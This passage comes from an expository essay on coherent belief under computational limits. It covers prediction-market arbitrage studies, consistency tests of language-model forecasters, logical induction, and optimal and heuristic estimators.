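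Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge described a financial version in 2009. A bank that bundles mortgages into many derivatives may know which mortgages are bad and can concentrate them in a few of the derivatives. Buyers can see which mortgages are in each derivative but, unlike the bank, don't know which derivatives are rigged. To find out, they would have to detect an unusually dense cluster in a large network, which is believed to be computationally hard.

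A hidden contradiction is therefore safe only if the agent's opponents can't find and exploit it. Some opponents might do so with more computing power. Peter Shor proved in 1994 that a quantum computer could factor numbers in polynomial time, so anyone with a large enough one would have the same advantage as the person who picked the primes. Others might have private knowledge that lets them exploit the contradiction with an ordinary laptop.

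The trick also requires the opponent to choose the number, so an agent that bets only on numbers it generated itself faces no trapdoor. If an agent has to quote prices on other people's numbers, it can treat each request as a warning and offer to buy at 1 cent and sell at 99. Long-dated tickets are riskier than short-dated ones because opponents have years to acquire faster machines.

### Arbitrage on Polymarket

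Real exchanges give some idea of which contradictions people exploit. On Polymarket, traders post offers to buy and sell in an order book, and no formula keeps the prices of different tickets consistent. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil, 2025) estimates that traders made about $40 million from arbitrage in Polymarket markets that resolved between April 2024 and April 2025. The data covered 17,218 yes-or-no questions and 86 million transactions. About half of the questions belonged to 1,578 groups of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the candidates in an election.

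Most kinds of arbitrage in the study require only addition. If YES and NO on the same question together cost less than $1, a trader can buy both and collect $1. If three candidates' YES tickets cost 45, 35 and 25 cents, which total $1.05, the matching NO tickets should cost about 55, 65 and 75 cents. Two of the three NO tickets will pay, so a trader who buys all three for $1.95 is sure to collect $2.

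Arbitrage between separate markets requires knowing how their questions are related. To find related markets, Saguillo and colleagues sorted markets by topic and closing date, then gave a language model the questions from two markets at a time. The model listed every combination of answers that could be true together. If it listed fewer combinations than two unrelated markets would allow, the two markets might be related. To shorten the lists, the researchers kept only the four most traded questions in each large market and combined the rest into one.

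For the 2024 US election, the model compared 46,360 pairs of markets and marked 1,576 as related. A stricter automatic test left 374, and checking by hand left 13. Many of the false matches either paired events whose connection was too weak, such as winning a swing state and winning the presidency, or confused the Senate with the House. The difficulty was in reading the questions correctly, and a trader who relied on a false match would have risked losing money.

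| Kind of arbitrage | Estimated profit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| YES and NO on one question | $10.6 million | 27% |
| All outcomes in one market | $29.0 million | 73% |
| Related questions in different markets | $95,000 | 0.2% |

Nearly all the profit came from opportunities that simple arithmetic could identify. The figure in the last row is probably too low, because the search covered only pairs of markets with the same topic and closing date. But the opportunities it found were small. In the linked election markets, the largest profit available at any one time averaged around $100.

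The total depends heavily on what counts as arbitrage. Saguillo and colleagues grouped each trader's purchases over 950 blockchain blocks, which is half an hour or more, so some of the profit may have come from price movements between purchases. *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets* (Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes, 2026) counted only trades that completed a full set of tickets within ten minutes, or that converted tickets within about ten seconds of buying them. It also left out the first row of the table, because Polymarket shows YES and NO as two views of a single order book. In a week of data, the two views matched exactly except for 20 isolated glitches. By this stricter count, profits for the same twelve months were $291,424, less than 1% of the earlier figure.

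### Contradictions that nobody bothers to remove

Gebele and colleagues also explain why some obvious contradictions persist. Polymarket lets traders exchange certain sets of NO tickets before the result is known. In a three-way race, NO on Ada and NO on Bolt together pay the same as $1 plus a YES ticket on Comet. A trader who buys the two NO tickets for $1.20 can immediately exchange them for $1 and a YES ticket on Comet, sell that ticket for 25 cents, and make 5 cents.

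There is no exchange in the other direction. If the three YES tickets cost 95 cents in total, a trader can buy them all but has to wait for the result to collect the dollar. If that takes a year, the return is about 5%, which is not much better than a savings account.

In order books from April and May 2026, Gebele and colleagues found 2,098 episodes of mispricing in the direction without an exchange and only 36 in the direction with one. Of 624 episodes they timed, 366 lasted at least 50 minutes. Anyone could have found these contradictions by adding up a few prices, but they persisted because removing them tied up money.

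Where traders can collect their profit immediately, competition has reduced it. Across the study, conversions earned about $1.09 million, 97% of total arbitrage profit. The median profit per conversion fell from about $1 in the first half of 2024 to 8 cents by early 2026. Kalshi reduces the cost of waiting in another way, by returning collateral that a trader's combined positions make unnecessary.

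Contradictions between markets can be just as simple. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *Semantic Non-Fungibility and Violations of the Law of One Price*, give the example of "a Republican wins in 2028" and "J.D. Vance wins in 2028". If Vance runs as a Republican, YES on the first and NO on the second together pay at least $1, so together they should never cost less than $1.

Cheng, Yang and Zou (2026), in *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets*, looked for a similar contradiction in basketball, where a bet that a team will win by two or more points should never cost more than a bet that it will win. They found 290 chances to profit in 8.59 million market states, mostly in the last minutes of games, with a median return of about 1%. A trader's two bets would both have paid if the favourite had won by exactly one point, but this never happened. The order books were so thin that only small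 bets were possible.

### Parlays priced on request

One might expect hard computation to matter most in parlays, which have grown quickly. On one weekend in September 2026, they made up 61% of Kalshi's volume of nearly $5 billion (Ramsey and Gouker, 2026, *Parlays Propel Kalshi To Back-To-Back Volume Records To Open Football Season*). Polymarket had opened parlays to all its users the month before (Tupikova, 2026, *Polymarket Opens Parlays to Everyone as Kalshi Starts Charging Makers*).

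*On-Demand Combinatorial Event Markets on Kalshi* (Nechepurenko, 2026) counted 7,611,594 combination markets created in one week of August 2026. Each combined an average of 8.7 bets from a pool of 83,701. Kalshi creates such a market only when someone requests that combination, and only about 35% of them showed any trading activity when Nechepurenko collected the data. *Kalshi Eyes On-Demand Prediction Markets For Concerts, Weather, And Maybe Flights* (Gouker, 2026) describes plans Kalshi published in November for similar on-request markets in concerts and local weather, where market makers would again supply the prices.

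A firm that quotes parlay prices sees each request first and can decline it or add a margin for its own uncertainty, whereas an LMSR has to accept every order. The firm would have no reason to quote on the strange orders in the #P-hardness proofs. With millions of parlays, some quotes probably contradict one another, but a bookie would have to request them one at a time and would get only the quotes firms chose to give. Firms protect themselves by limiting access, so they don't need to compute coherent prices.

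### Language models that contradict themselves

Language models now produce forecasts on almost any question, and researchers can measure how exploitable these are without placing a bet. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, treat a model's probabilities as the prices in a set of LMSR markets with b = $1, one for each question. Their measure of inconsistency is the largest profit an arbitrageur could guarantee. If the model gives p to an event and q to its opposite, this profit is

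−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q))

For example, if a model gives 50% to an event and 60% to its opposite, the arbitrageur moves the prices to about 45 and 55 cents and makes 1 cent whether or not the event happens. Paleka and colleagues count a profit of 1 cent or more as a violation. Answers of 89% and 1% also miss a total of 100% by ten points, but they allow a profit of 5.7 cents because the logarithmic rule penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily.

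One study tested models on ten kinds of logical relation. On questions from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, failed 58% of the checks comparing its answers about an event and its opposite, and 56% of those comparing its answers to the same question in different words. A person comparing the two answers would notice these mistakes immediately. The model made them because it answered each question separately.

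More consistent models also tended to be more accurate, though the strength of the correlation depended on the consistency check. Consistency about conditional probabilities had a correlation with accuracy of 0.92 on the website questions and 0.71 on questions based on news articles. Consistency about an event and its opposite had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to repair the forecasts. For each question, their program generated a related one and replaced the model's answer with the probability an arbitrageur would have moved it to. This reduced violations of the relation the program used, but it did not reliably reduce other violations or make the forecasts more accurate. Even for one relation, the repair can be incomplete. A model might give 50%, 60% and 70% to three successive rewordings of a question. Adjusting the first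 answer using the second gives 55%, and adjusting the second using the third gives 65%, so the two are still ten points apart.

### Measurements from 2026

Newer models still give inconsistent answers. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested fifteen models, including versions of GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5, on a stock's next-day return. They divided the possible returns into four ranges and asked about all 14 events built from these ranges, each in a separate session. With only four possible outcomes, a linear program finds the best Dutch book almost instantly.

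In one case, the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B assigned a probability of 40.00% to a small fall in a stock, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to either one, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. An arbitrageur who bought a third of a ticket on each of the first two events and sold a third of a ticket on the combined event would make 1.1 cents whatever the stock did.

Andrews and Sarkar measured the guaranteed profit per dollar of total face value, one of the measures that De Bona and Finger linked to distance from coherence. The average ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, but the more coherent ones again tended to be more accurate.

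Coherence also depended on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. Questions that linked two stocks or several days led to larger contradictions. So did irrelevant remarks, such as a note that the user's phone battery was at 70%. Asking GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 events at once removed nearly all the incoherence.

Averaging repeated answers helped only slightly, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times in 95% of cases. This consistency helps an exploiter, who can bet against the same mistake again.

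In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (November 2026), Yuan, Alur and colleagues developed a repair that worked better than the earlier one. They started with forecasts from GPT-5.1, which had access to news searches. For each question, they generated its opposite, a set of alternatives of which exactly one must happen, and a series of stricter and looser versions. They then trained a smaller model to read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and to revise the forecasts jointly.

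| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of nested events |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model with the reasoning | −9.3% | −83% |
| Average of ten forecasts | −6.6% | −53% |
| Moving to the nearest consistent forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
| Untrained model revising the forecasts | +4.0% | −100% |

A lower Brier score is better, so the two methods that removed every violation did less for accuracy than the two that left some in place. Without the written reasoning, the trained model's improvement in accuracy fell from 9.3% to 2.7%. This makes sense, because only the reasoning can show which of two conflicting forecasts rests on better evidence. Someone must still supply the logical relations, and the method handles only three kinds.

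None of these studies involved trading against a model. But if a company let a model buy and sell at its stated probabilities, an opponent could exploit it using only the arithmetic in these tests. The opponent would only need permission to ask two related questions and bet on both answers.

### Markets in knapsack problems

In one series of laboratory markets, profit came from hard computation. Bossaerts, Bowman and colleagues (2018), in *Asset Pricing under Computational Complexity*, had participants trade tickets on the solution to a knapsack problem, where the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits within a weight limit. Each of the 10 or 12 items had a ticket that paid $1 if the item belonged to the best set. Everyone knew every item's value and weight, so the only private information was what participants had worked out themselves.

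A small example from the paper shows how the problem can mislead. The weight limit is 2:

| Item | Value | Weight | Value per unit of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A natural method, the greedy algorithm, takes the items with the highest value per unit of weight first. It picks item 1, skips item 2, which no longer fits, and adds item 3, for a total value of 3, but item 2 alone is worth 3.5. In a market on this problem, only the ticket on item 2 would pay, and traders who relied on the greedy algorithm would sell it too cheaply.

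The market prices contained little information about the best set. They behaved as if a single trader were trying sets at random. The average participant's solution was better than the one the prices implied, and participants whose solutions were closer to the best set earned more.

Prices were worse when the problem was harder for the greedy method, as measured by the number of items someone has to place correctly before the method can finish. In the example, this number is one, because placing item 2 first is enough. The number of possible full knapsacks did not affect how good the prices were.

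Some participants did learn from the market. Heavy trading in a cheap ticket led them to improve their solutions, presumably because they inferred that somebody knew it was underpriced. In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, more people found the best set with a market than when working alone.

These problems were hard for people but trivial for computers. Twelve items have only 4,096 possible subsets, and a laptop can check them all in well under a second, so a participant who secretly used one could have won every bet.

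### Maymin's argument about P and NP

Maymin (2010), in *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP*, makes a much more general claim about computation and profit. Most finance professors believe the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis, which holds that nobody can predict future prices from past ones. Most computer scientists believe that P and NP differ. Maymin argues that these two beliefs can't both be right.

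The argument begins with a record of n days on which a price went up or down. On each day a trader could have bet on a rise, bet on a fall, or stayed out, which gives 3ⁿ trading histories, or about 3.5 billion for 20 days. Checking whether one history made money takes a single pass through the record, but trying them all takes exponential time. If P = NP, traders could find every profitable pattern quickly, and their trading would remove it. Otherwise, as the record grows, there will be some patterns that no trader finds. To argue in the other direction, Maymin describes how to encode an NP-complete problem in market orders, so that an efficient market would solve it.

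Maymin recognises that this first version is too loose, because one of the 3ⁿ histories contains the correct bet for every day, and anyone can write it down afterwards. He therefore requires a strategy to be a fixed rule that depends only on the last t days. The number of possible rules is still enormous, but that alone does not make the search hard.

Suppose a trading rule looks at whether the market rose or fell on each of the last three days, then either bets on a rise or stays out. There are eight possible patterns and so 256 rules. A program can go through the record once, add up the gains and losses that followed each pattern, and bet on a rise after the patterns with a positive total. This finds the most profitable rule without trying all 256. The search becomes hard only if something makes the choices depend on each other, such as a limited budget.

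Past profit also isn't enough to show that a market is inefficient, because with so many possible trading rules, some will do well by luck. Deciding whether a profit is statistically significant requires a model of how prices would behave without the pattern. Maymin acknowledges this difficulty, which economists call the joint hypothesis problem, and more computing power doesn't remove it.

The most serious problem is the meaning of "efficient". Maymin describes the efficient market hypothesis as the claim that nobody can consistently make money from public information. If a pattern is too well hidden for any trader to find, nobody makes money from it, so the market is still efficient by this definition. It is inefficient only relative to a trader with unlimited computing power. Jasmina Hasanhodzic, Andrew Lo and Emanuele Viola suggested in 2009 judging efficiency relative to the time and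 memory that traders have, and the logical induction criterion is relative in the same way.

One objection Maymin anticipates is that fast approximate methods could keep markets efficient. He replies that even if 99% of strategies fail, finding one that works would be extremely valuable. That is true, but someone still has to find it. *Markets are competitive if and only if P != NP* (2026) takes Maymin's result as a premise and concludes that, under its own assumptions, no market can be both efficient and competitive. Any weakness in Maymin's result therefore also weakens this conclusion.

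Maymin's evidence comes from momentum strategies, which buy whatever has recently risen. He reports that their profits vary with the amount of past data in the way his theory predicts. But momentum is one of the simplest trading rules, and thousands of professionals know about it. If it still makes money, that is probably not because nobody could compute it.

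## Can a market criterion specify ideal reasoning for AI?

An agent's designer might care about exploitation even if nobody will ever bet against the agent. Garrabrant and colleagues propose the standard that good reasoning about mathematics should produce prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. That standard could be right even if every program that meets it is too slow to use.

### One condition and its consequences

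The algorithm built from MarketMaker and TradingFirm is one way to produce a sequence of prices that meets the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues do not offer it for practical use, but compare it with Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts data by weighing every computable hypothesis by its simplicity and predictive record. No program can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, but researchers can use it as an ideal to compare real methods with. Logical induction offers a similar ideal for mathematical claims, and a program can carry it out, given enough time.

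Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen properties that people had wanted from a reasoner without logical omniscience. The main argument for the market criterion is that most of these properties follow from this single condition. Earlier proposals had trouble with even the basic ones. For example, no program can approximate the method that Marcus Hutter and colleagues published in 2013.

Some of the consequences have no obvious connection with trading. If the axioms don't refute a sentence, its limiting price is at least C × 2^(−κ), where C is a positive constant and κ is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. So a simple sentence has a higher minimum price than a complicated one. If an infinite list of axioms, such as those of set theory, is consistent, a logical inductor's limiting price for "the first n axioms all hold" stays above some fixed positive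 level, however large n is. By contrast, a reasoner who gave each axiom an independent 50% chance would think it almost impossible for the first thousand to hold together.

Four of the seventeen properties remain open problems: running efficiently, choosing what to think about, reasoning from suppositions that turn out to be contradictory, and giving a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.

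### Nonsense on any finite number of days

The criterion puts no limit on the prices on any particular day. If two markets differ on only finitely many days, either both are logical inductors or neither is. To see why, suppose someone alters a logical inductor's prices on a few days and a trader can exploit the result. A second trader could store the altered prices in its program, skip those days in the original market, and place the first trader's orders on all other days. Skipping a few days changes its total profit by a limited amount, so it would exploit the original market too, which is impossible.

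The same argument works if the first trillion days are altered. Any real AI system will run for only finitely many days, so nobody could tell from a record of its prices whether it meets the criterion.

The theory of polynomial time has the same weakness. A program can store the answers to any finite set of questions in a table, so the theory never implies that a particular question is hard. In Aaronson's example, playing perfect chess on an ordinary board would take about 10⁶⁰ steps. That number is a constant, so polynomial-time limits alone can't explain why someone who knows the rules doesn't know the best move. Aaronson replies that statements about growing inputs have usually been a good guide to inputs of realistic size, and should count as explanations until someone shows otherwise.

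Aaronson also argues that knowledge is often the ability to answer an endless family of questions. Someone who knows that 43 × 37 = 1591 usually knows it by knowing how to multiply. On this view, a standard of reasoning can reasonably concern whole sequences of claims, as most of a logical inductor's guarantees do.

This defence is weaker for logical induction than for polynomial time. Programmers have decades of experience with polynomial-time algorithms, and the constants in their running times are rarely absurd. Logical inductors have no such record, and there is no computable bound on how long their prices take to become reliable. A stricter criterion could limit each trader's total gains. The known algorithm has such limits, but they depend on the arbitrary order in which it lists the traders, and they quickly become enormous. A useful version of this criterion would need small limits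 for simple traders.

### The choice of polynomial time

A market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit may still be exploitable by one that needs n^(log n) steps. Ignoring that trader's profits can look arbitrary.

Aaronson's best evidence that polynomial time is a natural boundary comes from Alan Cobham, who in 1965 characterised it without mentioning computers or running times. Cobham listed some functions that anyone should be able to compute efficiently, such as adding and multiplying, and some ways of building new functions from old ones, such as applying one after another. The smallest class that contains these functions and allows these constructions is exactly the class of polynomial-time functions. One of Cobham's rules limits how fast numbers can grow, which could be seen as indirectly assuming polynomial time. In the 1990s, Daniel Leivant, and separately Stephen Bellantoni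 and Stephen Cook, found characterisations that avoid this limit.

The choice of polynomial time also helps in proving the theorems. The traders in Garrabrant and colleagues' proofs often must track their open bets and check which ones the deductive process has settled. A polynomial-time trader still runs in polynomial time with this bookkeeping added.

Limits on traders other than polynomial time may also be reasonable. The theory provides a standard for each class of traders, and an agent can meet one standard while failing another. That seems acceptable for bounded reasoners, since any standard a program can meet must exclude some traders.

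### Classical logic in the rules of the market

Logical induction assumes classical logic, because a world counts as plausible only if exactly one of φ and "not φ" is true there, even if the axioms never settle φ. The market therefore can't provide an independent argument for classical logic.

In *Market Logic II* (2025), Abram Demski tries to find out which logic a market would produce without that assumption. Demski starts with goods that can have any price from zero to $1 and need never settle at either end. The market maker offers every contract it can offer without risk, and some of these contracts behave like logical connectives. For example, a trader who sells a share of G short sets aside $1 and owes the value of G, so the position is worth $1 minus the price of G and acts as "not G". A contract that pays the value of whichever of two goods is worth more acts as "or".

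| Contract | Value if G is at 60 cents | Value if G is at $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Not G | 40 cents | $0 |
| The better of G and not G | 60 cents | $1 |
| The worse of G and not G | 40 cents | $0 |
| G plus not G, capped at $1 | $1 | $1 |

In classical logic "G or not G" is always true, so it should always be worth $1. The better-of contract is worth $1 only when G is worth exactly $0 or $1. The capped sum of G and not G is always worth $1, but the capped sum breaks another classical rule, that "G or G" means the same as G. If G is worth 60 cents, the capped sum of G and G is worth $1.

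Demski concludes that the bets in Dutch book arguments are often "rigged" in favour of the conclusion. For example, the argument that the prices of bets on a statement and its negation must add up to $1 assumes that one of the two bets will certainly pay. An intuitionist, who doesn't accept that every statement is either true or false, has no reason to assume this. Sam Eisenstat has worked out an unpublished version of logical induction for intuitionistic logic, in which the two prices need not add up to $1. Assuming that either the statement or its negation holds recovers classical probabilities.

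The objection makes little difference for claims that a finite calculation can settle, because the ticket ends up worth zero or $1, and at those values Demski's contracts agree with classical logic. It matters more for sentences that the axioms leave open and for vague claims, and Demski tentatively reads the new logic as a logic of vagueness. The objection also matters to anyone who wants to base the theory of belief on betting alone. *Markets are fundamental* proposes that betting odds safe from Dutch books, rather than probability distributions, encode an agent's beliefs. Whether such odds have to form a probability distribution then depends on how the bets are settled.

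### Guidance for agents that cannot comply

A program with a polynomial running time can't satisfy the criterion for polynomial-time traders. So among such programs, a careful forecaster and one that prices everything at 50 cents both fail, and the criterion doesn't rank them. Staffel's defence of coherence as an ideal depends on judging which of two imperfect agents is closer to it. A comparable defence of logical induction would need a measure of how much money simple traders can make from each agent.

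Limited agents don't always do better by becoming closer to an ideal. Aaronson describes a 1985 result by the game theorist Abraham Neyman about the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, two players earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 4 and the other earns nothing. If both know that there will be 100 rounds, perfectly rational players defect in the last one, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. They then have no reason to cooperate in the 99th round either, and so on back to the first. They earn 100 points each, instead of the 300 they would earn by always cooperating. But if neither player has enough memory to count to 100, and both know this, cooperating in every round can be an equilibrium.

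Other conclusions about ideal agents do hold for limited ones. Robert Aumann proved that perfect Bayesians with the same starting beliefs can't agree to disagree, and Aaronson showed that this remains true when they can exchange only a limited amount of information. So a theorist has to check each result separately.

Garrabrant and colleagues answer that impractical ideals have been useful before. Solomonoff's theory combines many predictors, giving more weight to those that are accurate and simple, and practical programs that combine predictors work in a similar way. Logical induction might likewise inspire programs whose parts look for mistakes in the combined prices. This is a reasonable hope, but it concerns what people might invent after studying the ideal. The criterion doesn't specify how an agent with an hour to think should use that hour. The known algorithm can't even prioritise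 one question, such as Goldbach's conjecture, over others.

Computer scientists have met the same problem in auctions. A standard design for selling many items at once gives them to the bidders who value them most, but working out who should get what can be intractable. Eric Neyman's *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes the field's usual response, to look for the best solution that someone could carry out, and applies it to belief. Two other theories follow this approach by defining a good estimate partly by how much computation it takes.

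### Optimal polynomial-time estimators

*Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators* (Kosoy, 2016) begins with a bet on a licence plate. A friend sees the number 7614829, says it is composite, and offers odds of 10 to 1 to anyone who will bet that it is prime. About one in sixteen numbers of that size is prime. This number isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the chance to a little under a quarter, so the bet is worth taking. The number is in fact 271 × 28099, but someone with only a few seconds to decide did nothing wrong by accepting.

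The definition replaces the friend with a random source of questions. At each difficulty level k, the source draws a yes-or-no question x. Let t(x) be 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. A polynomial-time program P is an optimal estimator if, for every other polynomial-time program Q,

average of (P(x) − t(x))² ≤ average of (Q(x) − t(x))² + ε(k)

where ε(k) eventually becomes smaller than 1 divided by any polynomial in k. In other words, no efficient program has a noticeably better Brier score. The definition involves no traders, and it doesn't require the estimates to obey the laws of probability.

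Kosoy proves that, under suitable conditions, optimal estimates behave approximately like probabilities. They are calibrated, and the estimates for two mutually exclusive properties add up to an estimate for "one or the other". Any two optimal estimators for the same problem give nearly the same answers on average. The theory can also handle some false suppositions. For example, mathematicians could sensibly discuss what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false, but once it was proved, strict logic allowed anything to follow from that supposition. Garrabrant and colleagues have no guarantee that a logical inductor answers such questions well. Kosoy shows that if it is hard enough to tell that a question lacks some property, we can still define the probability that its answer is yes, supposing it has that property.

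It is harder to guarantee that an optimal estimator exists. If the programs may consult a short "advice" string for each difficulty level, one exists for every problem, under a looser definition of a negligible difference. But the advice names the best short program, and there may be no way to compute that advice. A program doesn't need it if it can generate practice questions with known answers, as it can for factoring by multiplying primes. It then tries every program up to a certain length on the practice questions and uses the one with the best score. Kosoy's construction tests 2,047 candidates on 10,000 questions when programs can be up to 10 bits long, but it would have to test about 2 × 10³⁰¹ candidates if they could be up to 1,000 bits long. The number of candidates stays polynomial only because the permitted length grows very slowly.

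Without advice, some problems have no optimal estimator. Suppose there is just one question at each level, such as whether the 2ᵏ-th decimal digit of π is a 7. At every level, either a program that always answers 0% or one that always answers 100% is exactly right. An optimal estimator has to do about as well as both programs, so it must be almost certain of the right answer every time. If no efficient program can calculate these digits, they have no optimal estimator, and even the sensible answer of 10% doesn't qualify. A logical inductor's price, however, approaches 10 cents for such a sequence if no efficient method can find a pattern in it.

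Kosoy's standard works best when the questions are drawn at random from a large pool and a known amount of work will settle each one. Under this standard, if one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, the optimal estimate for some problems is always 50%. But proving that an estimator is optimal will often be difficult, because it means proving that no efficient program can do better.

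### Heuristic estimators

Mathematicians often estimate a probability by treating events as independent until they notice a connection. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, illustrate this with twin primes, pairs of primes that differ by two. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N. If x and x + 2 were independent, there would be about N/(ln N)² pairs. But if x is odd, so is x + 2, which doubles the chance that x + 2 is prime. With this and the other known corrections, the estimate rises by about 30%. Assuming independence gives a badly wrong estimate for x and x + 1, since one of them is always even.

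A heuristic estimator would be a program that does this systematically. It takes a quantity and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess, which later arguments may overturn. Christiano and colleagues want its guesses to have six properties:

- A known constant's estimate is the constant itself.
- Estimates add up as averages do (linearity).
- For any proof that a quantity is at least zero, some corresponding argument keeps the estimate at or above zero (respect for proofs).
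- Irrelevant arguments change nothing.
- Repeating or reordering arguments changes nothing.
- If no argument connects two quantities, the estimate for their product is the product of their estimates.

In 2022 they knew of no estimator with all six properties. As a test case, they proposed estimating how often a Boolean circuit, a network of simple logical operations, outputs 1 on random inputs. In one small example, two parts of a circuit each seem to be on 3/8 of the time, and the output is 1 when exactly one of them is on. Treating the parts as independent gives 2 × 3/8 × 5/8, or about 47%. The true answer is 25%, because the two parts share an input. A more elaborate method, which tracks chosen correlations, often produced probabilities below zero or above one. Neyman's thesis later gave an algorithm for circuits that satisfies linearity and respect for proofs.

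The computational difficulty lies in finding the arguments. Any circuit's output can be written as a sum of products of its inputs, though for a circuit with n inputs the sum can have 2ⁿ terms. For example, "exactly one of a and b is 1" equals a + b − 2ab. Applying linearity and independence to the inputs gives 1/2 + 1/2 − 2/4 = 1/2, which is exact. An estimator that did this for every circuit would be counting the inputs that make the output 1, which is #P-hard. The definition avoids this by requiring the estimator to use only the equations that somebody has proved to it. Someone else has to find those proofs, as with a proof checker, which can run quickly even though proofs are hard to find.

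Some probabilities can be estimated by argument but not by sampling. SHA-256 is a standard hash function that scrambles its input into a 256-bit output. If it behaves like a random function on 256-bit inputs, the chance that some input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No feasible number of trials could test this. A logical inductor might come to rely on such arguments, but only after similar ones had predicted well.

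The weakness of the approach is that valid arguments can mislead. Suppose A, B and C are each either 1 or −1, and nothing more is known, so the estimate of their sum is zero. A proof that A = 1 should raise the estimate to 1. If B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and the proof has made the estimate worse. Christiano and colleagues expect that someone who searches for misleading arguments will usually find them. That would be a serious problem if an AI system chose the arguments for its own reliability.

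*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* contrasts heuristic estimators with a proposal by Barak, in which an estimate should look reasonable to every observer in a large, fixed class. Logical induction is closer to Barak's proposal, with all efficient traders as the observers. A heuristic estimator only has to account for the arguments it is given. This requirement is less demanding, but the quality of the estimate then depends on who supplied the arguments.

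### What intractability spoils

Intractability does the most harm when engineers want to use a specification of ideal reasoning as a target to approximate. They couldn't tell how close a system was to being a logical inductor, because its behaviour so far would be consistent with its being one or not. Even one day's prices can be PPAD-hard to approximate. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a limited subject with a small collection of very fast traders, and using ordinary optimization methods to find nearly stable prices. This might work well, but the theorems wouldn't explain why, because they assume that every polynomial-time trader takes part.

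Testers need much less, because one profitable trader is enough to reveal a flaw. The studies of language models found many flaws with a linear program or a few sums. But a system that passes could still have contradictions that no tester has the computing power to find. Testers also need a finite measure, such as guaranteed profit per dollar of tickets, because a system can lose any finite amount and still meet the criterion.

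A theorist who wants to prove something about agents needs to know only that logical inductors exist and what properties they have. Garrabrant and colleagues expect logical inductors to replace logically omniscient agents in game theory, economics and models of AI. The researchers are particularly interested in AI systems that reason about programs, including themselves, for which probability theory's assumption of omniscience fails. The algorithm's speed doesn't affect such proofs, but it affects how far they apply to real systems. For example, a logical inductor eventually learns to trust its later prices more than its current ones, but that doesn't show that an AI system with a fixed computing budget should defer to its later self on any particular decision.
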